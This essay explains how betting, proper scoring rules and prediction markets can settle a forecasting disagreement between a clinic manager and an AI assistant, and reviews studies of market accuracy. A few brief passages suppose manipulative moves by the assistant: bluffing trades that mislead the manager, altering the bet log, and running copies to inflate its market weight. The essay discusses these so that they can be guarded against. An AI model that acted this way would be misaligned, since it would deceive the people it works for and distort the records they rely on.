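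A candid forecast may also fail to change what the person does. Some researchers described the evidence of insincere answers as good news for democracy, reasoning that people who misreport a belief can still act on the accurate one. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) casts doubt on this reading. The manager could privately come round to the assistant's view and refuse to sell the contract at $0.55, yet still end the calls out of pride.

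### How much one result proves

Suppose patients miss 17% of their appointments, so the event they bet on happens. The assistant gave it a probability of 0.80 and the manager gave it 0.30, so the result favours the assistant's forecast by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7 to 1. If patients had missed 12%, the event would not have happened, and the result would have favoured the manager's forecast by 0.70/0.20, or 3.5 to 1. The second ratio is larger because the assistant's forecast was further from 50%.

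These ratios, called likelihood ratios, show how far to revise an earlier opinion of whose number was better. An outsider who trusted both equally would be about 73% confident in the assistant's number after it won. A colleague who had watched the assistant forecast well for years might start with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. If the assistant then lost, the colleague should divide 9 by 3.5, which still leaves odds of about 2.6 to 1 in its favour. The size of the bet, whether $1 or $1,000, and the price, whether $0.40 or $0.70, don't affect these calculations.

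A single loss is weak evidence because good forecasters often lose bets. If the assistant's probabilities are right and the two of them repeat the bet on separate questions with the same pair of forecasts, they would need about nine bets, on average, to build up evidence of 100 to 1 in the assistant's favor. With closer forecasts of 0.60 and 0.50, they would need nearly 230. Most arbitration will therefore rely on records of many bets, which markets can keep automatically.

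Winning also doesn't show that the winner's reasons were good. A bus strike could push missed appointments above 15%, and the assistant would win for a reason unrelated to its argument. The contract could cancel the bet if the buses stop, but nobody can list every such event in advance.

The loser of a bet may not accept the result. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace bet £500 with John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, that he could demonstrate its curvature. Wallace did so along a straight stretch of canal, and the referee ruled in his favour. Hampden rejected the ruling and spent years attacking Wallace.

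### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known bet of this kind ran for ten years. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, expected growing populations to run short of resources, and had said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find more resources, or substitutes for them. He offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, as long as governments didn't control their prices.

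Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* recounts that Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. Under the terms Donella Meadows describes, they worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in 1980, for a total of $1,000. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

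All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. In *Luck or insight*, Pooley and Tupy (2020) put the fall in the real price of the basket at 36%. Ehrlich paid more than half the original $1,000 stake because US consumer prices had risen by nearly 60% over the decade. The stake was equivalent to almost $1,600 in 1990, and 36% of that is roughly what he paid.

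The clinic's contract pays the same whether patients miss 16% of appointments or 40%, but Simon and Ehrlich's payment grew with the size of the price change, so the cheque showed how wrong Ehrlich had been about the metals. The terms also limited Simon's winnings to the value of the whole basket, which he would receive if the metals became worthless, but set no limit on what he might have to pay.

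Many people took the result as proof that technology would overcome scarcity. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) tested this by working out who would have won the same bet at other times since 1900. Ehrlich would have won most of these bets. In the version of the paper published later, he won in about 62% of 99 ten-year periods. Hannah Ritchie repeated the exercise for Our World in Data in 2024, and Econlib reports that she also found the winner varied from decade to decade, because prices often swing widely.

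Concluding from this that Ehrlich was right would be just as hasty. The 99 periods overlap, so a single long boom in metal prices gives him many wins, and the century contains only about ten separate decades. The result also depends on the measure. Wages usually rise faster than consumer prices over the long run, so a bet on how many hours someone must work to buy the metals would have favoured Simon more often.

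Neither man stated a probability, so it is hard to say how much the result should count. If the prices had a 60% chance of falling over a given decade under Simon's theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, Simon's win favours his theory by only 1.5 to 1. That is weaker evidence than the clinic would get from one quarter of missed appointments. Simon's claim was about the long run, and metal prices go through booms and slumps that have little to do with population. He could have reduced the role of luck by betting on a larger basket of resources. According to Econlib, he always admitted that he might lose.

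### Why an offer to bet is evidence

The manager can learn from the assistant before the quarter starts. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities and correctly revise them based on what each has seen. He proved that if each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their two probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

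The reason is that a probability carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose that both parties would have said 0.50 before looking into the matter. The assistant then studied the booking records and moved to 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1, so its evidence multiplied the odds by 4. The manager thought about the patients and moved to 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7, so that evidence multiplied the odds by 3/7. If the two sets of evidence don't overlap, anyone who had both should multiply them:

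1 × 4 × 3/7 = 12/7,

which is a probability of about 0.63. Each of them can reach this figure just by hearing the other's number.

The answer depends heavily on the probability each party started from. Suppose that similar clinics exceed 15% only one quarter in five, and that both parties started at 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. The assistant's evidence must then have multiplied the odds by 16 and the manager's by 12/7. Multiplying the starting odds by both factors gives 48 to 7, or a probability of about 0.87, which is higher than either party's forecast. Averaging the two forecasts to get 0.55 would have been a mistake, because the manager's 0.30, though it sounded like disagreement, was above the starting point and so supported the assistant.

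Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to trade in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). They showed that people who start with the same beliefs and have no other reason to trade will not trade merely because they have learned different things, since each would wonder what the other knew.

Suppose the assistant offers to buy at $0.55 and the manager's probability is 0.30. The manager should ask how much more likely the assistant would be to make this offer if patients were going to stay away than if they weren't. If it would be more than about 2.9 times as likely, the offer should raise the manager's probability above 0.55, and selling no longer looks profitable. An offer from an assistant with a good record might well exceed that ratio. The manager would then have reason to revise the forecast, decline the bet, or both.

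The assistant should reason in the same way about the manager, who may know more about the patients than the booking records show. Suppose the manager is more than about 3.3 times as likely to be willing to sell at $0.55 when patients will turn up as when they won't. Then the assistant's probability should fall from 0.80 to below 0.55, and it should withdraw its offer.

An offer to bet is informative only if the assistant would sometimes not have made it. If the assistant offers to bet on every statement it makes, and risks only play credits that nobody counts, the manager learns nothing from the offer beyond the probability the assistant has already stated. The manager also needs to know roughly how often the assistant's forecasts of 0.80 come true.

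People do bet on their disagreements, so some of the assumptions must fail in practice. They start from different probabilities, overrate their own judgement, or enjoy betting. Two parties who learned from each other perfectly might never bet, which is a problem for market arbitration. An organisation that wants them to trade may have to subsidise the market, usually by running a market maker that expects to lose a little money.

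### Whether declining is a concession

In Christiano's scheme, an expert who declines to bet on what Judy will conclude has in effect conceded. Treating the manager the same way would be unfair, because a manager who declines may have changed their mind, but may also dislike gambling, be unable to afford a loss, or worry that an assistant with access to the booking system could alter the log.

People also decline bets that don't test the claim they made. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon turned them down because his predictions were about human welfare and most of their measures were about physical conditions. He wasn't conceding that people's lives would get worse.

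Disagreement over the odds can have the same result. In 2004 *Reason* magazine reported that the climate scientist Richard Lindzen was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. James Annan, another climate scientist, tried to arrange a bet with him. They exchanged proposals but never agreed on terms. An outsider who knows only that the talks failed can't tell which of them was less confident.

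A refusal is more informative when we know what terms were refused. A manager who claims to believe 0.30 expects to gain only 2 cents by selling at $0.32, probably too little to justify the paperwork. At $0.79, the expected gain is 49 cents. The assistant could offer that price with a stake of a few dollars and let someone at another clinic read the log. The clinic would cover the stake if the manager lost. If the manager still refuses, and has no objection to betting or to the wording, the manager's current estimate probably isn't 0.30.

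That would be a concession about the estimate, but it might not change the decision. If the manager moves from 0.30 to 0.38 in response to the assistant's offer, the calls still aren't worth keeping, because the threshold is 0.40. If the manager moves to 0.60, the calls are worth keeping, and the parties can keep them without placing a bet.

The clinic should therefore avoid a rule that whoever declines a bet loses the argument. Under such a rule, the assistant could win by proposing stakes that the manager can't afford, or contracts too complicated to read in the time available. It would be safer to let the manager decline without giving a reason, and to record the price, the stake and both forecasts anyway. When the quarter ends, the clinic can score the two forecasts as if the bet had taken place.

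## How a market combines bets and shifts influence to whoever has been right

To score the two forecasts when the quarter ends, the clinic needs a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Some rules encourage exaggeration. Suppose the clinic paid each party, in dollars, the probability that party had given to the actual outcome. An assistant that believes the probability is 0.80 would expect to earn 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = $0.68 by reporting 0.80, but $0.80 by reporting 1.

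### A rule that rewards honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule is a standard example. A forecaster who reports probability r scores b ln r if the event happens and b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, where b is a positive number that sets the size of the payments. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is

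b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

Its slope in r is b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is positive when r is below p, zero when r equals p, and negative when r is above p. So the best report is r = p. With b = 100 and a belief of 0.80, the assistant expects −50 if it reports 0.80, −59 if it reports 0.60 and −64 if it reports 0.95. (The scores are negative because the logarithm of a fraction is negative. The clinic can add a constant if it wants to hand out positive numbers.)

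If patients miss more than 15% of appointments, the assistant scores −22 and the manager −120, a difference of 98. If they don't, the assistant scores −161 and the manager −36, a difference of 125. Each difference is 100 times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a single bet (2.7 to 1 and 3.5 to 1, respectively), so adding log scores over many questions is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the logarithmic rule is the only proper scoring rule that can both pay forecasters and evaluate them by standard likelihood methods.

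The Brier score is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence less. Someone who gives a probability of 0.01 to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, and the worst possible score is 1. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, the penalty is 461 for the same forecast and 691 for a forecast of 0.001, and it has no upper limit.

### A market with two traders

Scoring gives the clinic two records, but the clinic still needs to combine the two forecasts into one. On an ordinary exchange, each trade needs someone to take the other side, and the clinic has only two parties. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes that the parties share one scoring rule and take turns. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own. Once the outcome is known, they receive the score of their own forecast and pay the score of the one they replaced.

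Suppose the clinic sets b = 100, counts the scores in dollars and opens the market at 0.50. The manager moves the price to 0.30, and then the assistant moves it to 0.80.

| | More than 15% missed | 15% or less missed |
|---|---|---|
| Manager (0.50 to 0.30) | loses $51 | gains $34 |
| Assistant (0.30 to 0.80) | gains $98 | loses $125 |
| Clinic, as sponsor | loses $47 | gains $92 |

By its own estimate, the assistant expects to make 0.8 × 98 − 0.2 × 125, or about $53. If it had stopped at 0.60, it would have expected $44. The clinic's result depends only on the opening and closing prices, because every payment in between goes from one trader to the next. Having more traders therefore doesn't raise the clinic's bill for the same final forecast.

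The same arrangement also works as a shop that sells contracts. Let q₁ be the number of contracts sold that pay $1 if the event happens, and q₀ the number that pay $1 if it doesn't. The automated market maker keeps track of

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)),

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of a contract on the event is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b)).

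To move this price from 0.30 to 0.80, the assistant buys about 223 contracts for $125. The price climbs as it buys, so it pays an average of 56 cents per contract. If the event happens, the contracts pay $223, for a profit of $98.

The clinic can work out its worst loss in advance. C starts at b ln 2 and is always larger than both q₁ and q₀, so the traders will have paid in more than the eventual payout minus b ln 2. With b = 100, the clinic can't lose more than $69. This possible loss is a subsidy that gives well-informed people a reason to trade when, by Milgrom and Stokey's argument, they would otherwise refuse to bet against each other.

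*Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) calls this market maker the de facto standard but says that choosing b is more art than science. If b is 10, the assistant can move the price from 0.30 to 0.80 for under $13, but so can anyone acting on a whim. If b is 1,000, the same move costs $1,253, and the price may never reach what the traders believe. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* sensibly suggests treating b as what the sponsor pays for information and setting it according to how much the question matters. For example, a clinic that stands to lose $10,000 can afford to risk $69 on the market.

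Experimental evidence suggests that the design helps when there are few traders. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used data from a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. They found that forecasts from Hanson's market maker were more accurate than those from an ordinary exchange, and the advantage seemed largest on questions that had few traders or had only just opened.

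The guarantee of honesty covers only people who care solely about their expected winnings and who trade once. A manager who dreads losing $51 will stop short of 0.30. Chen and Pennock explain that a trader who can come back later may gain by bluffing. The assistant could first push the price down to 0.30, as if it had seen good attendance figures, wait for the manager to be persuaded and lower it to 0.15, and then buy until the price reaches 0.80. By its own estimate, it would make $71 on average, compared with $19 if it had gone straight from 0.50 to 0.80. The clinic can prevent this by allowing each side one trade in a fixed order, but then neither can react to news.

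With one trade each, however, the closing price is the second trader's forecast. If both can keep trading, the result depends on who runs out of money. Suppose each has $100 and will risk all of it. The price settles at about 0.46 if the manager goes first and about 0.35 if the assistant does. Neither price is a sensible combination of the two beliefs. To produce one, the traders have to be more careful about how much they bet.

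### Betting in proportion to the edge

Gamblers have a rule for this, the Kelly criterion, which tells them what fraction of their wealth to bet if they want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. Let m be the market price and p the trader's belief. A trader whose p is above m should spend a fraction

(p − m) / (1 − m)

of their wealth on contracts that pay if the event happens. A trader whose p is below m should put (m − p)/m on the other side. Both fractions grow with the trader's edge, the gap between belief and price.

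Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when everyone in a market bets this way. They assumed that traders deal with each other, without a subsidy, and take the price as given. If wᵢ is trader i's share of all the wealth and pᵢ is that trader's belief, then supply equals demand at the price

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

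the average of the beliefs weighted by wealth.

If the manager and the assistant start with $100 each, the price is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. The assistant spends 25/45 of its money, or $55.56, and receives 101 contracts. The manager puts up 25/55, or $45.45, which is just enough to cover the other side of those contracts. If the event happens, the assistant has $145 of the $200, a share of 0.73. If it doesn't, the assistant has $44, a share of 0.22.

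The 0.73 matches an impartial outsider's confidence in the assistant's number after one win because payouts change traders' shares in the same way that Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of hypotheses, with the starting shares as priors. When the event happens, payouts multiply each trader's share by pᵢ/m, and when it doesn't, by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m). This happens even if the traders don't know Bayes' rule and never change their minds.

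Now suppose the two of them bet on five questions, with forecasts of 0.80 and 0.30 each time, and the event happens every time except the third.

| Bet | Price | Did the event happen? | Assistant's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.66 | Yes | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.74 | No | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.72 | Yes | 0.94 |

On a sixth question the price would be 0.77, close to the assistant's forecast. Nobody at the clinic has had to decide that the assistant is the better forecaster. The manager could still recover, because the assistant's share would fall to about 0.54 if two more events failed to happen.

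Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that, over any series of questions, the market's total logarithmic loss (its log score with the sign reversed and b = 1) exceeds any one trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share. For two traders who start with equal shares, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the series and even if an adversary picks the outcomes. For example, if 16 of the events happen in 20 questions like those above, the assistant's total loss is 10.0 and the market's is 10.7. A clinic that always split the difference at 0.55 would lose 12.8.

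A trader who starts with a share w of the wealth ends with a share of w × e^(M − T), where M is the market's total loss and T is the trader's. That share can't exceed 1, so the market's loss can't exceed the trader's by more than ln(1/w).

Few managers, though, would stake the full Kelly bet of 45% of their savings on one quarter's attendance, and many gamblers who follow the Kelly rule bet only a fraction of the amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting half the Kelly amount is the same as placing the full bet on a belief halfway between the trader's own and the price. If both sides do this, the price stays at 0.55, but money moves between them more slowly, and the assistant's share after a win is 0.61. If only the manager does it, the price rises to 0.63, as though the manager had half as much money. A person who bets less for fear of losing would therefore have less influence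 on the price than an equally well-informed program that bets the full amount. This is a good reason not to make the manager bet with personal savings.

### Whether the winners are the best forecasters

Real traders don't all follow Kelly's rule, so their wealth is a less reliable record of their accuracy than the theory suggests. Atanasov and colleagues followed forecasters through several seasons of a tournament and found that market earnings predicted the next season's ranking less well than Brier scores did. One large bet can largely determine a trader's earnings for the year, while a forecaster's Brier score is averaged over many questions. Still, when the researchers moved the top 2% of earners into a contest that scored probabilities directly, those traders did about as well as the forecasters who had qualified by their Brier scores.

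On a public exchange, money is a poorer guide to who has been right, because traders start with very different amounts. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the top 1% of wallets on Polymarket account for 79.2% of the participating capital, and warns that taking a financial risk doesn't show that someone is better informed. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* describes an analysis of 1.7 million accounts, which classed only 3.14% of users as skilled winners. For the clinic, a total of log scores is better evidence of accuracy than a bank balance and costs nothing to keep.

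### What the price means

The economist Charles Manski objected to reading prices as probabilities at all. His 2005 paper, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who each have a fixed budget and care only about expected profit, so they bet everything they have. A dollar buys three contracts at a price of $0.33, but only one and a half of the opposite contracts at $0.67. Both sides must buy the same number of contracts, so twice as much money has to be on the opposite side. In general, the price equals the fraction of the money that belongs to traders who think the probability is higher than the price.

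Many sets of beliefs fit the same price. At $0.55, traders who together hold 55% of the money think the event is more likely than the price implies. The average belief is lowest if those traders put the probability barely above 0.55 and everyone else puts it at 0, which gives 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. It is highest if those traders are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the probability just below 0.55, which gives about 0.80. So an outsider can't tell from a price of $0.55 whether the average trader agrees with our manager or with our assistant.

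Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that Manski chose the worst case. If traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's rule does, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, the price typically differs from that average by about a percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread out.

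On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated what average belief would fit both facts under several assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion. The answers all fell between 0.54 and 0.59. In a football contest where about 1,300 players per game stated probabilities, market prices were also close to the players' average, though slightly more extreme.

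This reply is persuasive for markets with many traders whose opinions overlap, but weaker for the clinic. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that the approximation may fail when beliefs are very spread out, especially if they fall into two clusters, and the clinic's only two beliefs are 0.30 and 0.80. If the manager and the assistant had equal budgets and bet everything, the price would be $0.50, even if the assistant believed 0.95. In the final version of his paper, Manski notes the result for logarithmic traders and concludes that, in general, the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

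People who use a market may not need the average opinion anyway. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper something of a red herring, because people who favour these markets claim that the price predicts well, and it can do that without matching the average opinion. In Kalshi's 2024 US election markets, Crane and Strumpf (2026) found in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who traded more than 5,000 times put 64% of theirs on Donald Trump, and they accounted for 79% of the volume. The price favoured Trump, so it reflected the heavy traders' view more than the casual ones'. The accuracy of such prices has to be judged from their record. In a market of two, the clinic can avoid the difficulty by asking both parties for their probabilities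 and weighting them by the formula.

### What an AI can stake

All of this assumes that the assistant has something to lose. For it to bet money, someone else has to provide the money. If the clinic does, it bears the loss when the manager wins. If the assistant's developer does, the developer gains a reason both to improve the forecasts and to care who wins arguments at the clinic.

Play credits are cheaper than real money, and they work surprisingly well with human traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention a comparison that found real-money and play-money football markets about equally good at predicting. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes prices on Manifold, where people bet play money, as well calibrated, although trades placed at random moved prices for weeks, particularly in markets with few traders. But people enjoy climbing a leaderboard, whereas a language model may or may not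 try harder to earn credits, depending on its training and instructions.

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a small pilot. Six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Three other models then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the model that had answered it, but not its name, and learned the results after every 25 questions. In the control runs they said yes or no. In the betting runs they also started with a million "LLMCoin", staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and were told to finish with as much as possible. Each predicting model did three runs of each kind, which made 5,400 predictions with bets and 5,400 without.

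The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). But the betting runs improved faster, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth, while the control runs went from 79% to 82%. The betting models may have benefited from the running balance in their feedback as much as from the bets.

The size of the stakes was more revealing.

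| Stake (LLMCoin) | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

The models bet more when they were more likely to be right, which plain yes-or-no answers would not have shown. The task made this fairly easy, since four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, so a large bet on one of those four was rarely a mistake. The pilot also did not compare stakes with the obvious alternative of asking for a probability, which could be graded with a proper scoring rule. Todasco proposes such rules for future work. In three of the runs the models bet slightly more than they had, so the software that runs the market should enforce the budgets.

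The assistant could instead stake its weight in later decisions. The clinic gives each party a starting weight of 0.5. After each question, it multiplies each weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This reproduces the Kelly table above without money, credits or trades. The method is still close to a market, since Chen and Pennock describe a close mathematical link between market makers like Hanson's and algorithms that learn which experts to follow.

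Weighting forecasters by their record is useful even if an AI assistant doesn't care about losing. A stake is supposed to make people careful and to show whom to believe. Indifference to losing defeats the first purpose but not the second, because the assistant still loses weight in the combined forecast when it forecasts badly.

The clinic does have to watch which questions count toward the weights. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.99 and the manager 0.90 on each of twenty easy questions, and all twenty events happen. Each one multiplies the odds in the assistant's favour by 1.1, and together they raise its weight from 0.50 to 0.87. The assistant gained this weight by being rightly more confident about easy questions, which is little evidence of how it will do on questions about reminder calls. Keeping separate weights for separate subjects would help, but each weight would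 be based on a shorter record.

### Starting shares and copies

The first few prices depend mostly on what each party starts with. Equal shares amount to a prior belief that the two forecasters are equally good. A colleague who already trusts the assistant at 9 to 1 should want it to start with a 0.9 share, which would put the first price at 0.75. The guarantee would then be weaker for the manager, because the market's total loss could exceed the manager's by up to ln 10, or 2.3, instead of 0.69.

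The clinic could arrive at the same price by accident, because an assistant is a program and anyone can run nine copies of it. If each copy opens an account with $100 and the manager has $100, the copies hold nine-tenths of the money and the price is again 0.75. The market then contains only two opinions, though it looks like a broad consensus among ten traders. The nine copies have the same training and use the same booking records, so if one is wrong, the others almost certainly are too.

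Copies do no harm if they share one endowment. Under Kelly betting, the price depends on how much money backs each belief, not on the number of accounts, so nine copies sharing $100 leave the price at 0.55. The clinic should therefore give money to each independent source of evidence, regardless of how many accounts it opens.

Independence is a matter of degree, however. Nine different models trained on much the same text will share many mistakes. If their errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of 0.8, the average of all nine is only about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent forecasters. But two copies of one model may deserve more than a single share if one has read the booking records and the other has listened to the receptionists' calls.

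Researchers who have put people and programs in the same market have had to balance their influence by hand. In *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2023) simulated markets in which programs arrive at random times and buy one contract at a time, so that they won't overwhelm human traders. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran live markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Each program had $500 and each of the 97 participating researchers had $25 per market. The team adjusted the market maker's settings to balance the influence of the two groups.

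The mixed markets had smaller average errors than the programs alone in four of six fields, and larger ones in marketing and education. In psychology, people trading without programs had an average error of 0.38, against 0.52 for the mixed market. With only five findings per field, these differences may be luck. But they are a reason not to assume that a balance of influence chosen in advance will suit every subject. A market that runs only once has no earlier results to use in correcting that balance.

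## How accurate prediction markets have been

The clinic's first market will have no track record, so the manager can judge its price only by how accurate other markets have been. Researchers have compared market prices with polls, with other ways of pooling forecasts, and with what eventually happened. How accurate the markets look depends a good deal on which comparison is used.

### Elections

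The longest record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, the University of Iowa's exchange. One type of contract pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so a price of $0.52 forecasts 52%. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared these prices with 964 polls from the five elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and it did especially well more than 100 days before the vote.

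Erikson and Wlezien (2008) replied, in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, that this comparison was unfair to polls. A poll measures how people would vote today. Early leads tend to shrink, and party conventions give candidates a temporary boost, so an August poll needs adjusting before it can serve as a forecast for November. If half of a typical August lead survives, a 10-point lead in August implies a 5-point margin in November. Erikson and Wlezien made this kind of adjustment using the historical relationship between polls and results, and the adjusted polls were more accurate than the market.

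The 964 comparisons also come from only five elections, so they are not independent. A market that leans the right way for most of one campaign will beat a hundred of that campaign's polls for the same reason.

Market prices, like polls, have known biases, and David Rothschild (2009) corrected both before comparing them in the 2008 elections. The corrected prices were more accurate than the corrected polls early in the campaign and in uncertain races. This seems the fairest of the three comparisons, although it covers only one election year. It also suggests comparing the clinic's market with the record of similar clinics. If those clinics exceed 15% missed appointments in one quarter out of four, the market has to be more accurate than a constant forecast of 0.25.

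Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on* reports that Kalshi's prices beat the polls in seven of eight key races in the 2024 US election. But Donald Trump won all seven swing states, so any source that leaned slightly more towards him than the polls did would have beaten them in almost every race. Contracts on Trump winning the presidency traded near $0.62 on election evening, which implies a probability of about 62%. That is only 1.24 times the probability from a 50% forecast, so his win is weak evidence that the market's forecast was better.

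Scoring forecasts every day of the campaign doesn't solve this problem. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, which compares a market with three statistical models in the 2024 elections, argues that an average daily Brier score can reward a flawed model whose errors happen to favour the eventual winner. It instead judges a model by whether a trader who bet on its forecasts would have made money. Election markets may not be the best markets for forecasting elections. Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, found that the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index gave better forecasts of Trump's chances than either polls or prediction markets.

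### Pooling forecasts without a market

Poll respondents say how they will vote, whereas market traders predict what will happen. It would be fairer to compare groups answering the same question. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised experiment that did this. Over two seasons of a forecasting tournament, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. Some traded in a market and were ranked by their earnings, while others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by their Brier scores.

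Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result, typically by moving it away from 50%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, because someone with all the evidence would often be more confident than any of them. The teams' lead was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

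In a later paper, Atanasov and colleagues conclude that organisations should rely on small crowds of their best forecasters. This is encouraging for the clinic, which could never attract a large crowd but could easily ask eight people for a numerical forecast every month.

### Will the finding replicate?

The best evidence of how accurate markets are on narrow, technical questions, which interest far fewer people than elections and wars do, comes from markets on whether published studies will replicate. Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, gave psychologists money to trade on 44 such studies. Researchers had finished repeating 41 of them by the time of the analysis. The market predicted the result correctly for 29 of these (71%), counting a final price above $0.50 as a prediction that the study would replicate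 and a price below $0.50 as a prediction that it would not. The traders' answers to a survey before trading, averaged for each study, were right 58% of the time.

The markets' accuracy varied in later rounds. Traders expected about 75% of 18 experimental economics findings to replicate, and 61% did. In a round on social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*, they expected 63% to replicate, and 62% did. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four projects with 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time, and their prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the average survey answer.

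So the advantage that Dreber and colleagues found for trading had almost disappeared. The traders in these projects knew something about which findings were sound, but the researchers could have learned most of it by asking them. The traders' knowledge was also limited, and Chakravorti and colleagues note that neither human crowds nor algorithms have consistently predicted replications with high accuracy.

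### The large exchanges

Polymarket and Kalshi have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, so their accuracy should be easy to measure. Their supporters often quote Brier scores, where lower is better. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports that, over some 90,000 predictions, Polymarket prices 12 hours before the outcome had a score of 0.058, compared with about 0.18 to 0.22 for sports betting lines.

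Most of this difference could come from the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every event a probability of either 0.06 or 0.94 will have a Brier score of about 0.056, while one forecasting only coin tosses can't do better than 0.25. Exchanges list many contracts whose outcomes are nearly certain. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected about 314,000 Kalshi prices from the last ten days of trading, and two-thirds of them were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. A low Brier score on such contracts is weak evidence of how well a market would settle a dispute between probabilities of 0.30 and 0.80.

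In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) studied 679 of Polymarket's largest markets. They call 515 of them well calibrated, with an average error of about 3 cents a week before settlement. But they selected these 515 because their prices were within 25 cents of the outcome, so the average error was bound to be small. Their figures imply an average error of about 16 cents across all 679 markets.

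Absolute error is also a poor measure because, unlike a proper scoring rule, it rewards forecasts that are more extreme than the forecaster's beliefs. Trump's contract traded at $0.67 a week before he won, which puts it in the study's low-quality group, although that may have been an excellent forecast. A contract on a US strike on Iran by the end of February 2026 cost $0.17 a week before it paid out, but one such miss proves little about the market's accuracy.

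Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?*, the most critical study of the 2024 election, examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the proper measure is calibration, and that by this measure the exchange was "almost perfectly accurate". The objection is partly right. If ten contracts cost $0.60 each and six of them pay, the market is perfectly calibrated but points the right way only 60% of the time. The exchanges also listed different questions, so the three percentages don't rank them fairly.

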